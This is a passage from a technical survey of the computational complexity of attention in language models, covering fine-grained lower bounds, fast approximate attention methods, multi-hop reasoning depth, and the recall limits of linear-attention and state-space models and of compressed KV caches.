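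Gupta and colleagues observed that the relevant dimension for these algorithms is the rank of the query or key matrix. If all the keys of a head with 128 coordinates lay in the same eight-dimensional subspace, the head would count as d = 8. A trained head with nearly low-rank keys might therefore be much easier to compute than its nominal dimension suggests, although the theorem requires the rank to be exactly low.

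Finding a better exponent for fixed d would be difficult. Huang and Chen's exponents match the best known for finding each query's largest inner product, a problem that attention can solve in the same dimension. For d of 4 or more, a faster attention algorithm would therefore improve on the best known algorithms for that problem.

If OVH is true, the running time cannot have a fixed exponent below 2 once d grows with n, however slowly. Gupta and colleagues proved near-quadratic hardness when d is 2 to a power proportional to log* n, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. It is 5 for every n between 65,537 and 2^65,536. Saha, Xu and Ye (2026), in *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH*, extended the underlying result to every efficiently computable dimension that grows without limit. Their proof packs many zeros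 and ones into each coordinate of a short vector of large integers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the initial version using number theory from OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Saha, Xu and Ye checked and edited it. Huang and Chen's reduction extends the result to attention, provided the entries may be large.

### How much error the bounds forbid

Until 2026, the lower bounds for attention with moderate entries applied only to very accurate algorithms. Gupta and colleagues ruled out fast algorithms with constant error, but only for entries that grow as a power of n. For d of order log n and B of order √(log n), a fast algorithm with an error of 0.01, which might be adequate inside a language model, remained possible.

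In September 2026, Haverbeck and colleagues proved that if OVH is true, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee any fixed additive error below 1/2 on every input with values between 0 and 1. An error of at most 1/2 is trivial to guarantee, because an algorithm can ignore the input and always answer 1/2. The theorem holds at the same orders of d and B as Alman and Song's bound.

The theorem also covers relative error. No truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee any fixed relative error below 1, which is the error of an algorithm that always outputs zero. This holds for errors measured entry by entry and for several standard measures of the error in the whole output matrix.

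Accepting a rougher answer therefore doesn't make the worst case easier. If d and B both grow at the rates in the theorem, then for any fast algorithm there are inputs on which it returns less than 0.51 for an output that should be close to 1, or more than 0.49 for one that should be close to 0. If either d or B grows slightly more slowly, the problem can again be solved in near-linear time, with an error that can shrink faster than any fixed power of n.

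The table collects the main results, using Alman and Song's scaling for B. The lower bounds assume OVH.

| Result | Head dimension d | Entry bound B | Additive error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Song, algorithm | At most order log n | Below order √(log n) | Any fixed power of 1/n | n^(1+o(1)) |
| Schröder and Mackey, algorithm | Below order log n | Order √(log n) | Below every fixed power of 1/n | n^(1+o(1)) |
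| Huang and Chen, algorithm | Fixed, at least 2 | Up to any fixed power of n | Any fixed power of 1/n | About n^(2−2/(⌊d/2⌋+1)) |
| Duman Keles and colleagues, lower bound | Above order log n | Order d^1.5 | n to a negative power that grows with d | Near n² |
| Alman and Song, lower bound | Order log n | Order √(log n) | Some fixed power of 1/n | Near n² |
| Gupta and colleagues, lower bound | 2 to a multiple of log* n | A power of n | A constant | Near n² |
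| Haverbeck and colleagues, lower bound | Order log n | Order √(log n) | Any constant below 1/2 | Near n² |

### One model at one length

The results in the table describe what happens as n grows without limit, and the lower bounds require d to grow too. But a trained model has a fixed head dimension, and its scores are also limited. Schröder and Mackey cite a 2025 proof by Veličković and colleagues that in any fixed Transformer with a finite vocabulary, the lengths of the query and key vectors stay below a limit that doesn't depend on n. With d and B both fixed, Alman and Song's algorithm takes near-linear time for any particular trained model once n is large enough.

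With bounded scores, attention also blurs eventually, because no key can keep a fixed share of the weight as n grows. But these effects can take an enormous number of tokens to appear. If the score bound levelled off at 55, the value measured in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest share the formula allows would fall noticeably below 100 percent only at about 10⁴⁸ tokens.

The lower bounds are just as hard to apply to a particular size. Haverbeck and colleagues prove that for each exponent below 2, attention is too hard for an algorithm with that exponent once the head dimension reaches some multiple of log n. Their theorem doesn't give the multiple. A head dimension of 128 is 6.4 times log₂ n at a million tokens, but nobody can tell whether that is enough to rule out an exponent of, say, 1.9.

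When a lower bound has explicit constants, they can make it trivial at practical sizes. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) studies summaries that replace the keys with a smaller number of groups, and constructs keys for which the number of groups an accurate summary needs grows exponentially with the largest score. However, a correction in the formula cancels this growth when the head dimension is too small compared with the logarithm of the number of tokens. At a million tokens, the head dimension must exceed about 350 before the bound reaches even two groups.

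For a head with 128 coordinates and a million tokens, the theorems don't usefully estimate how much work attention requires. Algorithms with worst-case guarantees save almost no work at that size, and the lower bounds don't rule out a method that does a thousandth of full attention's work. How much accuracy a faster method loses in a trained model depends on whether the model's queries and keys have the structure the method relies on.

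## Lower bounds on whole models rather than on one attention operation

The lower bounds so far apply only to programs that compute softmax attention. To cover models that do the same tasks in another way, a proof must show that a Transformer can do some task that no truly subquadratic model can.

### Finding similar documents

Alman and Yu found that comparing documents is such a task. They represent each document by a vector with one coordinate per keyword, which is 1 if the document contains the keyword and 0 if it doesn't. With the keywords "bank", "river", "loan" and "boat", the sentence "The boat drifted down the river" becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), "The bank approved the loan" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and "The bank by the river rents out a boat" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1).

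The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 0.82 for the first and third sentences, 0.41 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and second. The task is to find the most similar or least similar pair among n documents.

The hardness of finding the least similar pair follows almost directly from OV. Two documents have similarity 0 exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, so an algorithm that finds the least similar pair also determines whether an orthogonal pair exists. OV has two lists and this task has one, so the reduction merges the lists, adding one new keyword to every document from the first list and a different new keyword to every document from the second. Documents from the same list then always overlap, and only cross pairs can have similarity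 0. Allowing a multiplicative approximation doesn't help, because the algorithm must still return a pair with similarity 0 whenever one exists.

The proof for the most similar pair is more complicated because extra coordinates must make documents from the same list less similar than documents from different lists, which takes much longer vectors. The table shows how many keywords each bound requires. The constant c depends on which running-time exponent below 2 the theorem rules out.

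| Task | Keywords | Approximation that is still hard |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar pair | c log n | Within any factor |
| Most similar pair, one from each of two collections | c log n | Exact answer only |
| Most similar pair in one collection | n^(c/log log n) | Within any fixed power of log n |

For a million documents, the formula in the last row gives about 25 keywords if c = 1 and about 15,000 if c = 3, but the number of keywords grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The text a language model would have to read is therefore only slightly longer than n, so a bound of nearly n² in the number of documents is also nearly quadratic in the length of the text.

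A lower bound on every algorithm for a task also applies to any model that performs it. A model that ran in O(n^1.9) time and always found the right pair would be an O(n^1.9) algorithm for the task, whatever its layers computed. If OVH is true, no such model exists.

### How one attention head solves the task

Alman and Yu also show that a single attention head, with small networks before and after it, can detect an orthogonal pair. The head works like the elementary reduction in the third section, including the extra all-zero key, but each document's token supplies both a query and a key. The score of two documents is −3 ln n times the number of keywords they share, and each token's value is the number of keywords in its document.

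If a document shares no keyword with some other document, its output is at least about 1/2. Otherwise, its output is at most ℓ/n², where ℓ is the number of keywords in the list and n is the number of documents. For a million documents and 128 keywords, that bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The second network takes all the outputs as input and checks whether any is large.

Similar constructions decide whether any pair's similarity is above, or below, a given threshold. Similarity can take only about ℓ³ different values, so a binary search over thresholds finds the highest or lowest value in a few runs.

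This gives another proof that attention is hard to compute, since a fast way to evaluate the head would solve the task quickly. But the construction assumes more than a Transformer has in ordinary use. Each document is a single token with its keywords already marked, whereas a language model takes words as input and needs earlier layers to combine them into one vector. The final network also takes all n outputs as input at once. A standard Transformer processes tokens separately between attention layers, so it would need another attention layer to collect the answer.

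### How close the task is to practical use

Alman and Yu mention plagiarism detection and team matching as practical cases, and conclude that any subquadratic approach must lose accuracy on tasks involving document similarity. The theorem supports this conclusion only for worst-case collections of enormous size.

A text of a million tokens might hold 10,000 paragraphs of 100 tokens each. With 128 keywords, comparing all 50 million pairs directly takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations. A model with a billion parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over the text takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, even without counting attention. That is over 100,000 times as many as the direct comparison. No lower bound on running time can exceed the time of a method that works, so this argument can't rule out a linear-time model of that size until the text reaches about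 1.6 billion paragraphs.

A linear-time model may still fail on much smaller collections for other reasons, such as having too little memory to hold the documents. Some similarity tasks are also easier than others. A plagiarised document is usually far more similar to its source than to anything else, so hashing can find such pairs in truly subquadratic time, as the example below shows.

### Many heads and many layers

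A Transformer with L layers of H heads each performs LH attention operations. Even if one operation takes quadratic time, computing many together might take less time than computing each separately. For instance, evaluating a polynomial of degree n at one point takes about n steps, but evaluating it at n points together takes about n times a power of log n, far less than the roughly n² steps that separate evaluations would take.

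*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such saving is possible for Transformers in general if the 3-OV Hypothesis is true. The 3-OV problem is to decide, given three lists of vectors of zeros and ones, whether some triple, one from each list, has no coordinate in which all three vectors are 1. In the desk-sharing example, this means finding three people who can share two desks because they never all need one on the same day. The hypothesis is that solving this problem takes n^(3−o(1)) time for lists of n vectors with dimension of order log n.

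The proof uses the Transformer's weights to store the third list, with one vector c for each head:

1. Each token carries a vector a from the first list and a vector b from the second. One extra token carries zeros.
2. The query is −a, multiplied by a large number. The key is b with every coordinate set to 0 where c is 0.
3. The score is then a negative multiple of the number of coordinates in which a, b and c are all 1.
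4. The value is 1 for ordinary tokens and 2 for the extra token.

For example, with a = (0, 1, 1, 0), b = (1, 0, 1, 0) and c = (1, 1, 0, 0), the key becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Its inner product with a is 0, so the three people can share two desks. In general, if t vectors b complete a triple with a and c, the head averages t ones and one 2, which gives (t + 2)/(t + 1). This is 2 if t = 0 and at most 3/2 otherwise. The model adds up the outputs of all its heads and layers, so the total over n tokens is 2nLH if there is no such triple and at least 1/2 less if there is one.

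An algorithm that evaluated every such model much faster than LHn² would therefore solve 3-OV too quickly. The bound holds even if each output may be off by up to 1/(10n). It covers models whose numbers of layers and heads grow as powers of n. If LH grows more slowly than any power of n, the bound for a single head already gives nearly the same total.

The 3-OV Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than OVH. An O(n^(2−ε)) algorithm for OV would solve 3-OV in O(n^(3−ε)) time if run once for each vector c in the third set, but no derivation of the 3-OV Hypothesis from OVH is known. Saha and colleagues also base their theorem on SETH, but SETH's refutation removes that support.

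When the vectors have about n coordinates, Saha and colleagues do not need that hypothesis. They assume instead that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices exceeds n² by a factor of some fixed power of n. For circuits built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, they show that computing LH heads takes as many operations as LH separate matrix multiplications, up to factors smaller than any power of n. The proof adds a separate variable to every score and differentiates the sum of all the exponentials with respect to these variables. Each derivative is the exponential of one score, so taking its logarithm recovers the score. By a theorem of Baur and Strassen, computing all the derivatives takes at most a constant factor more operations than computing the sum, so a small circuit for the Transformer would give a small circuit for all the matrix products.

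The 3-OV construction also shows a limit of full attention. A Transformer that takes about LHmn² steps, where m is the vector dimension, can solve 3-OV only if LHm is at least close to n. A model can therefore match a Transformer without solving 3-OV at every length.

### The cost of training

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a model's gradients, relies on the same principle as Baur and Strassen's theorem. A fast exact circuit for attention would therefore also give fast gradients. The lower bound for training has to rule out the case where the gradients can be computed quickly but the outputs cannot.

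Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, oᵢ the output for token i, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to the score is

∂loss/∂sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ gᵢ · (vⱼ − oᵢ)

The gradient for a value vⱼ is the sum of wᵢⱼgᵢ over all i. The gradient for a query is a sum of keys multiplied by score gradients, and the gradient for a key is a sum of queries multiplied by score gradients. Like the attention output, each gradient combines up to n terms using the attention weights. The straightforward method uses two large matrix products to compute attention and five more to compute the gradients, including one that recomputes the scores.

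According to Huang and Chen, Alman and Song proved that computing the gradient of attention has the same threshold as computing attention, an entry bound of order √(log n). *RoPE Attention Can Be Trained in Almost Linear Time* (2024) gives a similar result for rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The paper's lower bound assumes SETH, so that bound now needs a proof that starts from OV. Gupta and colleagues showed that, for a fixed head dimension d, computing the gradient takes about n^(2−1/d) steps, as does computing the output.

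These results are about computing the gradient of full attention to within a small error. They don't show that training a different kind of model must take quadratic time.

### Following a chain in few layers

Subquadratic models can also do worse than full attention on tasks that an ordinary program solves in nearly linear time. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task called k-hop induction heads, in which the model must make k hops in a row. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the token right after it, as in associative recall.

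In the text D E C D B C A B A, the last token is A. The previous A is followed by B, the previous B by C, the previous C by D, and the previous D by E, so four hops from the last token lead to E.

A Transformer doesn't need a separate layer for each hop. One layer gives each token a copy of its predecessor, and a second finds the destination of one hop from every position. In each later layer, every token looks up the destination stored at its own destination, which doubles the number of hops:

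| Position and token | After layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8, B | 6 | 4 | None |
| 6, C | 4 | 2 | None |
| 4, D | 2 | None | None |

In layer 4, token 9 attends to position 6, retrieves the destination 2 stored there, and reaches E. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, with one head per layer and vectors whose dimension doesn't grow with n.

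They also trained Transformers on 100-token texts made from four symbols. Four-layer models performed well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, which matches the formula. The attention patterns in the trained models resembled those in the construction.

Designs that pass information through a small memory can't double hops in this way. The chain in the example runs from the end of the text to the beginning, but a recurrent network reads from the beginning, so when it reaches "D E", nothing it has read so far shows whether that pair will matter. Sanford and colleagues use lower bounds on how much several parties must communicate to follow such a chain, and these bounds need no unproved hypothesis. In the table, "size" means the number of heads times the vector dimension times the bits per number.

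| Model with fewer than k layers | What it needs to make k hops |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network or state-space model, such as Mamba | A state of order n/k⁶ bits per layer |
| Linear attention | Size times features per head of order n/k⁶ |
| Window of w tokens plus every g-th token | Size times (w + n/(gk)) of order n/k² |

The factor k⁶ makes the first two bounds weak in practice. Ignoring constants, the bound for a recurrent model is about 16,000 bits for two hops in a million tokens, and only one bit for ten hops. One linear-attention head with a 128 × 128 state and 16-bit numbers holds 262,144 bits. The theorem therefore shows that the designs scale differently, but it doesn't imply that a model of that size will fail.

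Adding some full-attention layers to a linear-attention model doesn't entirely remove the difference from full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, for a task that applies a sequence of functions, even many linear-attention layers can't replace the missing full-attention layers. For two functions, *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gives a lower bound of order √n for a hybrid with one attention layer, compared with n log n for one attention layer alone. So the recurrent layers may help, but it isn't known whether √n is enough.

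At least one mechanism that also takes quadratic time is more powerful than full attention. *Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) considers questions such as which country Sam lives in, given that Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada. A single layer of ordinary attention needs almost n heads for the general version of this task, while the paper's variant needs one. The variant first computes a weighted sum over all tokens k for each token j, and each query i then combines the results for all j. Each step takes about n² operations, and together they cover n³ triples (i, j, k).

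### Keeping the depth advantage at lower cost

Prompted by the k-hop results, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Fast attention mechanisms* whether a subquadratic form of attention could keep the same ability. Their method, Approximate Nearest Neighbor Attention (ANNA), uses locality-sensitive hashing, which is more likely to give two vectors the same address if they are close together.

One simple hash draws a random plane through the origin and records which side each vector is on. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 fall on the same side 86 percent of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.3 about 60 percent. The results from 27 planes together form an address. Among a million unrelated keys with a similarity of 0.3 to the query, on average about one shares the query's address. The key with a similarity of 0.9 shares it only 1.5 percent of the time, so a search needs about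 66 separate tables to expect one match. For n keys, that is roughly n^0.3 tables, which gives about n^1.3 steps for n queries.

ANNA works as follows:

1. For each table, hash every key. At each address, keep the sum of the values stored there and a count.
2. For each query, look up its address in every table.
3. Add up the sums and the counts, and divide.

With high probability, every key within distance r of the query contributes and no key farther than cr does, for a chosen factor c. The running time is about n^(1+3/c²) with the best hash functions, so the exponent is 1.33 for c = 3 and 1.03 for c = 10. The output can differ greatly from that of softmax attention on the same queries and keys. Liu and colleagues compare the tasks that the two kinds of model can perform, without requiring equal outputs.

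Their comparison uses Massively Parallel Computation, a model of large computer clusters. Many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, alternate between working alone and exchanging messages. Sanford and colleagues had shown that a Transformer can carry out R rounds of such a computation in R + 1 layers, and that a cluster can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, though it may need n² machines. For ANNA, the simulation works in both directions with close to n machines.

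As a result, ANNA can make k hops in a number of layers proportional to log k. It can also simulate any low-rank attention model, including linear attention, with only a constant factor more layers. The constructions in the proofs send each message to a numbered address and need only exact matches between queries and keys, so they use the same kind of table as the recall program in the second section.

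Approximate nearest neighbor attention (ANNA) can follow chains efficiently without contradicting the lower bound for finding similar documents. Following a chain requires many exact lookups, which hashing makes fast. Finding the most similar pair may require comparing keys that all lie at nearly the same distance. If the orthogonal vectors hypothesis (OVH) is true, no truly subquadratic ANNA model can find the most similar pair on every input.

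ANNA's k-hop construction needs vectors whose dimension grows as a small power of n, whereas full attention can use a fixed dimension. The evidence from trained models is also limited. Hashing isn't differentiable, so Liu and colleagues trained a softmax model and then converted it to ANNA. On a task of finding pairs of numbers that sum to zero modulo 37 among 32 tokens, the converted model made no errors with eight hash tables. On one-hop recall over 100 tokens, the lowest error rate was about 10 percent, and reaching it took more than 32 tables. That many lookups save little or no computation on an input of 100 tokens.

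### More layers and reasoning tokens

A model can also do more computation by using more layers or writing out intermediate steps before it answers, but the lower bound for similar documents counts all of this work. As n grows, a model with linear-time layers would need nearly n layers to reach n² steps. A model that does a fixed amount of work per generated token would need to write nearly n² tokens. A full-attention model takes up to about n steps per token, so nearly n tokens could be enough. Calling an external program doesn't avoid the bound, because the program's running time counts too.

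For k-hop tasks, written steps take much less computation. A model with attention can write down the result of each hop and use it to find the next one. Sixteen hops through a million tokens then take about 16 million comparisons per head, far fewer than the 5 × 10¹¹ in a full causal pass. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer Transformer can solve the task with a number of reasoning tokens proportional to k, and that it needs at least k unless its size is of order n/k⁶. A recurrent model gains less from writing steps, because it can't look up a pair that its memory no longer holds.

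The tokens can replace depth only if they contain intermediate results. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that, for tasks such as deciding whether a network is connected, a Transformer still needs on the order of log n layers even with polynomially many blank "pause" tokens. The result applies when the model's width is at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, and the proof assumes that a cluster of machines needs about log n rounds to distinguish one large ring from two rings of half the size. Blank tokens pass through the layers in parallel with the rest of the text, so they add memory and width but no sequential steps.

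## How much a fixed-size memory can recall

A program can do exact recall quickly if its table of keys can grow with the text. Linear attention and state-space models keep a memory of fixed size. They spend the same time on every token, however long the text, but can recall only what that memory still holds.

### Linear attention as a running sum

Linear attention leaves out the exponential, so the weight of an earlier token is just the inner product of the query and that token's key. As in the polynomial method described earlier, one running total can then serve every query. In linear attention this total is called the state. Each token adds the outer product of its key and value, a table of every key coordinate multiplied by every value coordinate, which has d² entries if both vectors have d coordinates. Leaving out normalisation, the rule is

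Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Reading the state with a query gives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the inner product of its key and the query.

*Linear Transformers Are Faster After All* (Buckman and Gelada, 2024) gives operation counts on the order of n²d for the pairwise method and nd² for the running sum. With n = 1 million tokens and d = 128, the running sum needs about 7,800 times fewer operations. The state also replaces the KV cache in decoding. A 128 × 128 state uses as much memory as the cached keys and values of 64 tokens, and its size stays the same as the sequence gets longer.

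The drawback is that the entries share the same space. A state returns every stored value exactly only if the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and two dimensions allow at most two such keys. Suppose each value is a single number, so the state is a pair of numbers. If the key (1, 0) has value 10 and the key (0, 1) has value 20, the state is (10, 20). A query equal to the first key returns 10, and one equal to the second returns 20.

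Adding a third key, (0.6, 0.8), with value 30 adds (18, 24) to the state, which becomes (28, 44). The first key now returns 28 instead of 10. The extra 18 is interference, equal to the third value times the inner product of the first and third keys, 0.6. Overlapping keys interfere less in full attention because the exponential can make the weight on a similar but wrong key very small.

### Gates, the delta rule and state-space models

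A forget gate multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new entry, so old entries fade. The delta rule first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here βₜ sets how much of the correction to apply. In the example, the state (10, 20) returns 22 for the third key. With β = 1, the delta rule writes only the missing 8, which adds (4.8, 6.4) to the state. The table shows what each rule returns after all three keys, when the gate's forget factor is 0.5.

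| Query | Correct value | Plain sum | Forget gate | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key | 10 | 28 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| Second key | 20 | 44 | 34 | 26.4 |
| Third key | 30 | 52 | 39.5 | 30 |

The gate reduces interference here, but it also distorts entries that had no interference. After only two keys, the gated state returns 5 for the first key, while the plain sum returns the correct 10. The delta rule returns the newest entry exactly and disturbs the older ones less. It can also update a stored value. If the first key appeared again with value 50 while the state was (10, 20), the delta rule would replace the 10 with 50, while the plain sum would return 60.

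State-space models come from control theory and use other names for the same parts. Mamba, the best-known one, multiplies its state by a decay factor at each token, adds the product of the input and a vector B, and reads the result with a vector C. The input acts as the value, B as the key and C as the query. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, list the update rules of ten such designs, including these:

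| Design | What it does to the old state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | Leaves it unchanged |
| Mamba-2 | Applies one decay factor per head |
| Gated linear attention | Applies one decay factor per key coordinate |
| DeltaNet | Applies the delta rule |
| Gated DeltaNet | Applies one decay factor per head and the delta rule |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Applies one decay factor per key coordinate and the delta rule |

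Plain linear attention also had trouble in training. When Buckman and Gelada put it into GPT-2 and changed little else, the model learned less well than the original. The gap grew with the context length, even though the articles in the training data averaged only about 500 tokens.

### The counting argument

A state of s bits has at most 2ˢ possible values. Once a model has read a text, everything it writes without rereading the text depends only on the state, so it can produce at most 2ˢ different copies. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to show that if a text consists of L random tokens from a vocabulary of D, the chance of a perfect copy is at most 2ˢ/Dᴸ. If the state is ten bits smaller than the text requires, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024. A different update rule, more weights or more computation per token can't raise this bound.

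This argument does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, so the refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect it, and neither would a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors.

The limit holds even if the model has to return only one token, as with the list of numbered strings in the second section. Someone with a saved copy of the state could ask for the first token, restore the state, ask for the second, and so on until they had the full text, so the state must contain all of it. If the model is allowed to be wrong sometimes, the required memory still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

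*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves this for four tasks: returning the token at a given position, associative recall, completing a repeated phrase, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. Writing out reasoning steps doesn't help, because the model produces them from the same state.

The limit also applies to some tasks that don't look like recall, such as deciding whether a network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. Wen and colleagues encode a string of bits as a network by giving each bit a point and joining that point to one of two hubs, depending on the bit's value. A final connection links the points for two neighbouring bits. It joins the two hubs' groups into a tree if the bits differ, and closes a loop if they are equal. The final connection could link any neighbouring pair, so the model has to remember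 almost the whole string.

A recurrent model can get around this limit by looking things up in the original text. Wen and colleagues prove that a recurrent model that writes out its reasoning can solve every problem an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, if it also has a search tool or a single full-attention layer at the end.

### Compressing the KV cache

A developer could instead keep full attention and try to shrink its cache. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves a similar limit for this approach. Any algorithm that approximates attention's outputs within a fixed relative error, with probability at least 9/10, needs on the order of nd bits of memory once the head dimension d exceeds some multiple of log n.

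Their proof uses two people, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice has a table of bits with n rows and d columns. She gives the algorithm n tokens whose values are the rows. The keys are nearly perpendicular vectors that she and Bob agreed on beforehand.
2. She sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory.
3. To read row i, Bob gives the algorithm a query equal to a large multiple of key i. Nearly all the weight goes to that key, so the output is close to row i.

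Bob can read any bit of the table this way, so by a classic result in communication complexity, the memory must have on the order of nd bits.

The construction works at realistic sizes. If a million random keys have 128 coordinates each, and every coordinate is plus or minus 1/√128, there is about a 99 percent chance that no two keys have an inner product above 0.7. In that case, if Bob multiplies his key by 93 and the head doesn't rescale the scores, the right key gets about a million times the weight of all the others combined.

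An ordinary cache stores a key and a value for each token, which takes 32d bits per token with 16-bit numbers. If the constant in the bound were 1, the cache could at most be compressed by a factor of about 32, for instance by using fewer bits per number. But no method can compress it by a factor that grows with the length of the text and still work on every input.

The bound holds even for sparse attention patterns, because Bob's query already puts nearly all its weight on one key. To exploit the sparsity, an algorithm would have to identify in advance which keys will matter. For small head dimensions, the bound falls to the order of d·eᵈ bits and stops growing with n, but at d = 128 that number is too large for this exception to be useful in practice.

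*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) studies the smallest error achievable when future queries come from a probability distribution, and finds that even partial information about this distribution makes better compression possible. Without that information, a method may discard the passage needed to answer a later question.

### What the count permits at practical sizes

A linear-attention layer with 16 heads, each with a 128 × 128 state of 16-bit numbers, holds about 4.2 million bits. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a million arbitrary tokens take 17 million bits. One layer could store at most about 247,000 of them, but 48 such layers hold about 200 million bits, enough for nearly 12 million tokens.

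Ordinary text needs less space because much of it is predictable. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a full-attention model with about 340 million parameters. Its average loss on most tokens of educational web text was about 3.4 bits per token. At that rate, an ideal compressor based on the model would store a million tokens in about 3.4 million bits, which would fit in a single layer.

Counting bits therefore doesn't rule out recall over a million tokens. But the count assumes that the model uses every bit perfectly, and a sum of overlapping outer products uses them far less efficiently. It takes experiments to measure how much a state can hold in practice.

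### Early experiments on recall and copying

The first experiments showed large gaps in recall but did not establish that memory size was the cause. Arora and colleagues traced most of the gap between gated convolutions and attention to tokens that required recall. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that on those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat Hyena, a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion parameters.

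Their explanation concerns how convolutions move information more than how much memory the model has. A convolution filter moves information by the same distances whatever the text. If one key reappears after two tokens and another after six, the model needs separate channels for the two distances. Linear attention avoids this problem because it finds a key by its content.

Jelassi and colleagues tested copying on models with about 160 million parameters. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 random letters from about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba needed. In another test, the researchers trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters and then had them copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately beyond the training length, while a Transformer with a suitable way of encoding positions stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. A string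 of 1,000 letters contains only about 4,700 bits, which would fit in 150 numbers of 32 bits, so Mamba probably didn't fail because its memory was too small.

The Transformers had learned to find where the last few letters they had written appeared in the original string, and to copy the letter that came next. Their accuracy began to drop when the string contained the same run of five or more letters twice.

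Jelassi and colleagues found similar gaps in pretrained models. A Transformer with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding one person's number in a phone book with at least 70 entries. Shuffling the words of a passage made copying harder for both kinds of model, but especially for Mamba. Even the largest Mamba model never copied a shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly, which suggests that it had relied partly on the predictability of ordinary text.

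Recall also depends on whether the question comes before or after the text. When Mamba was given a short sequence to look up before the text, it succeeded on texts much longer than those in training, because it only had to store the sequence and check for a match. Its accuracy on longer texts was poor when the sequence came after the text.

### How many pairs a state can hold

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derive a formula for the effect of interference. In a space with many dimensions, random keys are nearly perpendicular, so each stored pair adds only a small error. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their typical size grows with the square root of the number of pairs. To return the right token, the model has to give it a higher score than every other token in the vocabulary, some of which get a boost from the errors. For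 F pairs, a vocabulary of V and a state with E entries available for values, the chance of a correct answer is about

Φ(√(E/F) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below x. The formula describes a simplified, purely linear Mamba with one layer, asked for one value. With V = 8,192, the second square root is 4.25. For 90 percent accuracy, the first must be about 5.53, which takes about 31 entries per pair.

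Lindqvist and Orvieto measured almost the same ratio in trained models. They gave single-layer models a list of random key-value pairs followed by several queries. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved about one pair for every 32 state entries. With a vocabulary of 32,768, plain linear attention retrieved one for every 36. Increasing the parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million had much less effect than changing the size of the state.

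At this ratio, a layer with a larger state of 131,072 entries should retrieve about 3,600 pairs. In a test with 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

The models use only a small part of their raw memory. In the smaller vocabulary, half the tokens are keys and half are values, so a pair carries at most 24 bits. But 32 entries of 16 bits take up 512 bits, more than twenty times as many.

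In a second task, the same kind of layer had to reproduce 4,096 random tokens, receiving the correct earlier tokens as it went. All the designs had states of the same size, but their results differed widely:

| Design | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention, one decay factor per head | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention, one per key coordinate | 66.8% |
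| Kimi Delta Attention | 48.5% |

The last two did worse because their gates kept erasing part of the memory. In Kimi Delta Attention, 44 percent of the key coordinates lost more than half their content at each token.

The best designs needed about 30 to 35 entries per random token. At that rate, the 48-layer model from the earlier calculation, with 12.6 million entries, could copy roughly 360,000 to 420,000 random tokens, compared with nearly 12 million by the bare count. This extrapolation assumes that the capacities of different layers add up, as Koren and colleagues found in simplified Mamba models, where recall depended on the number of layers multiplied by the state dimension. A fixed-size memory may therefore be too small for a million arbitrary tokens, although few real tasks require a model to remember every token.

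### Capacity that training leaves unused

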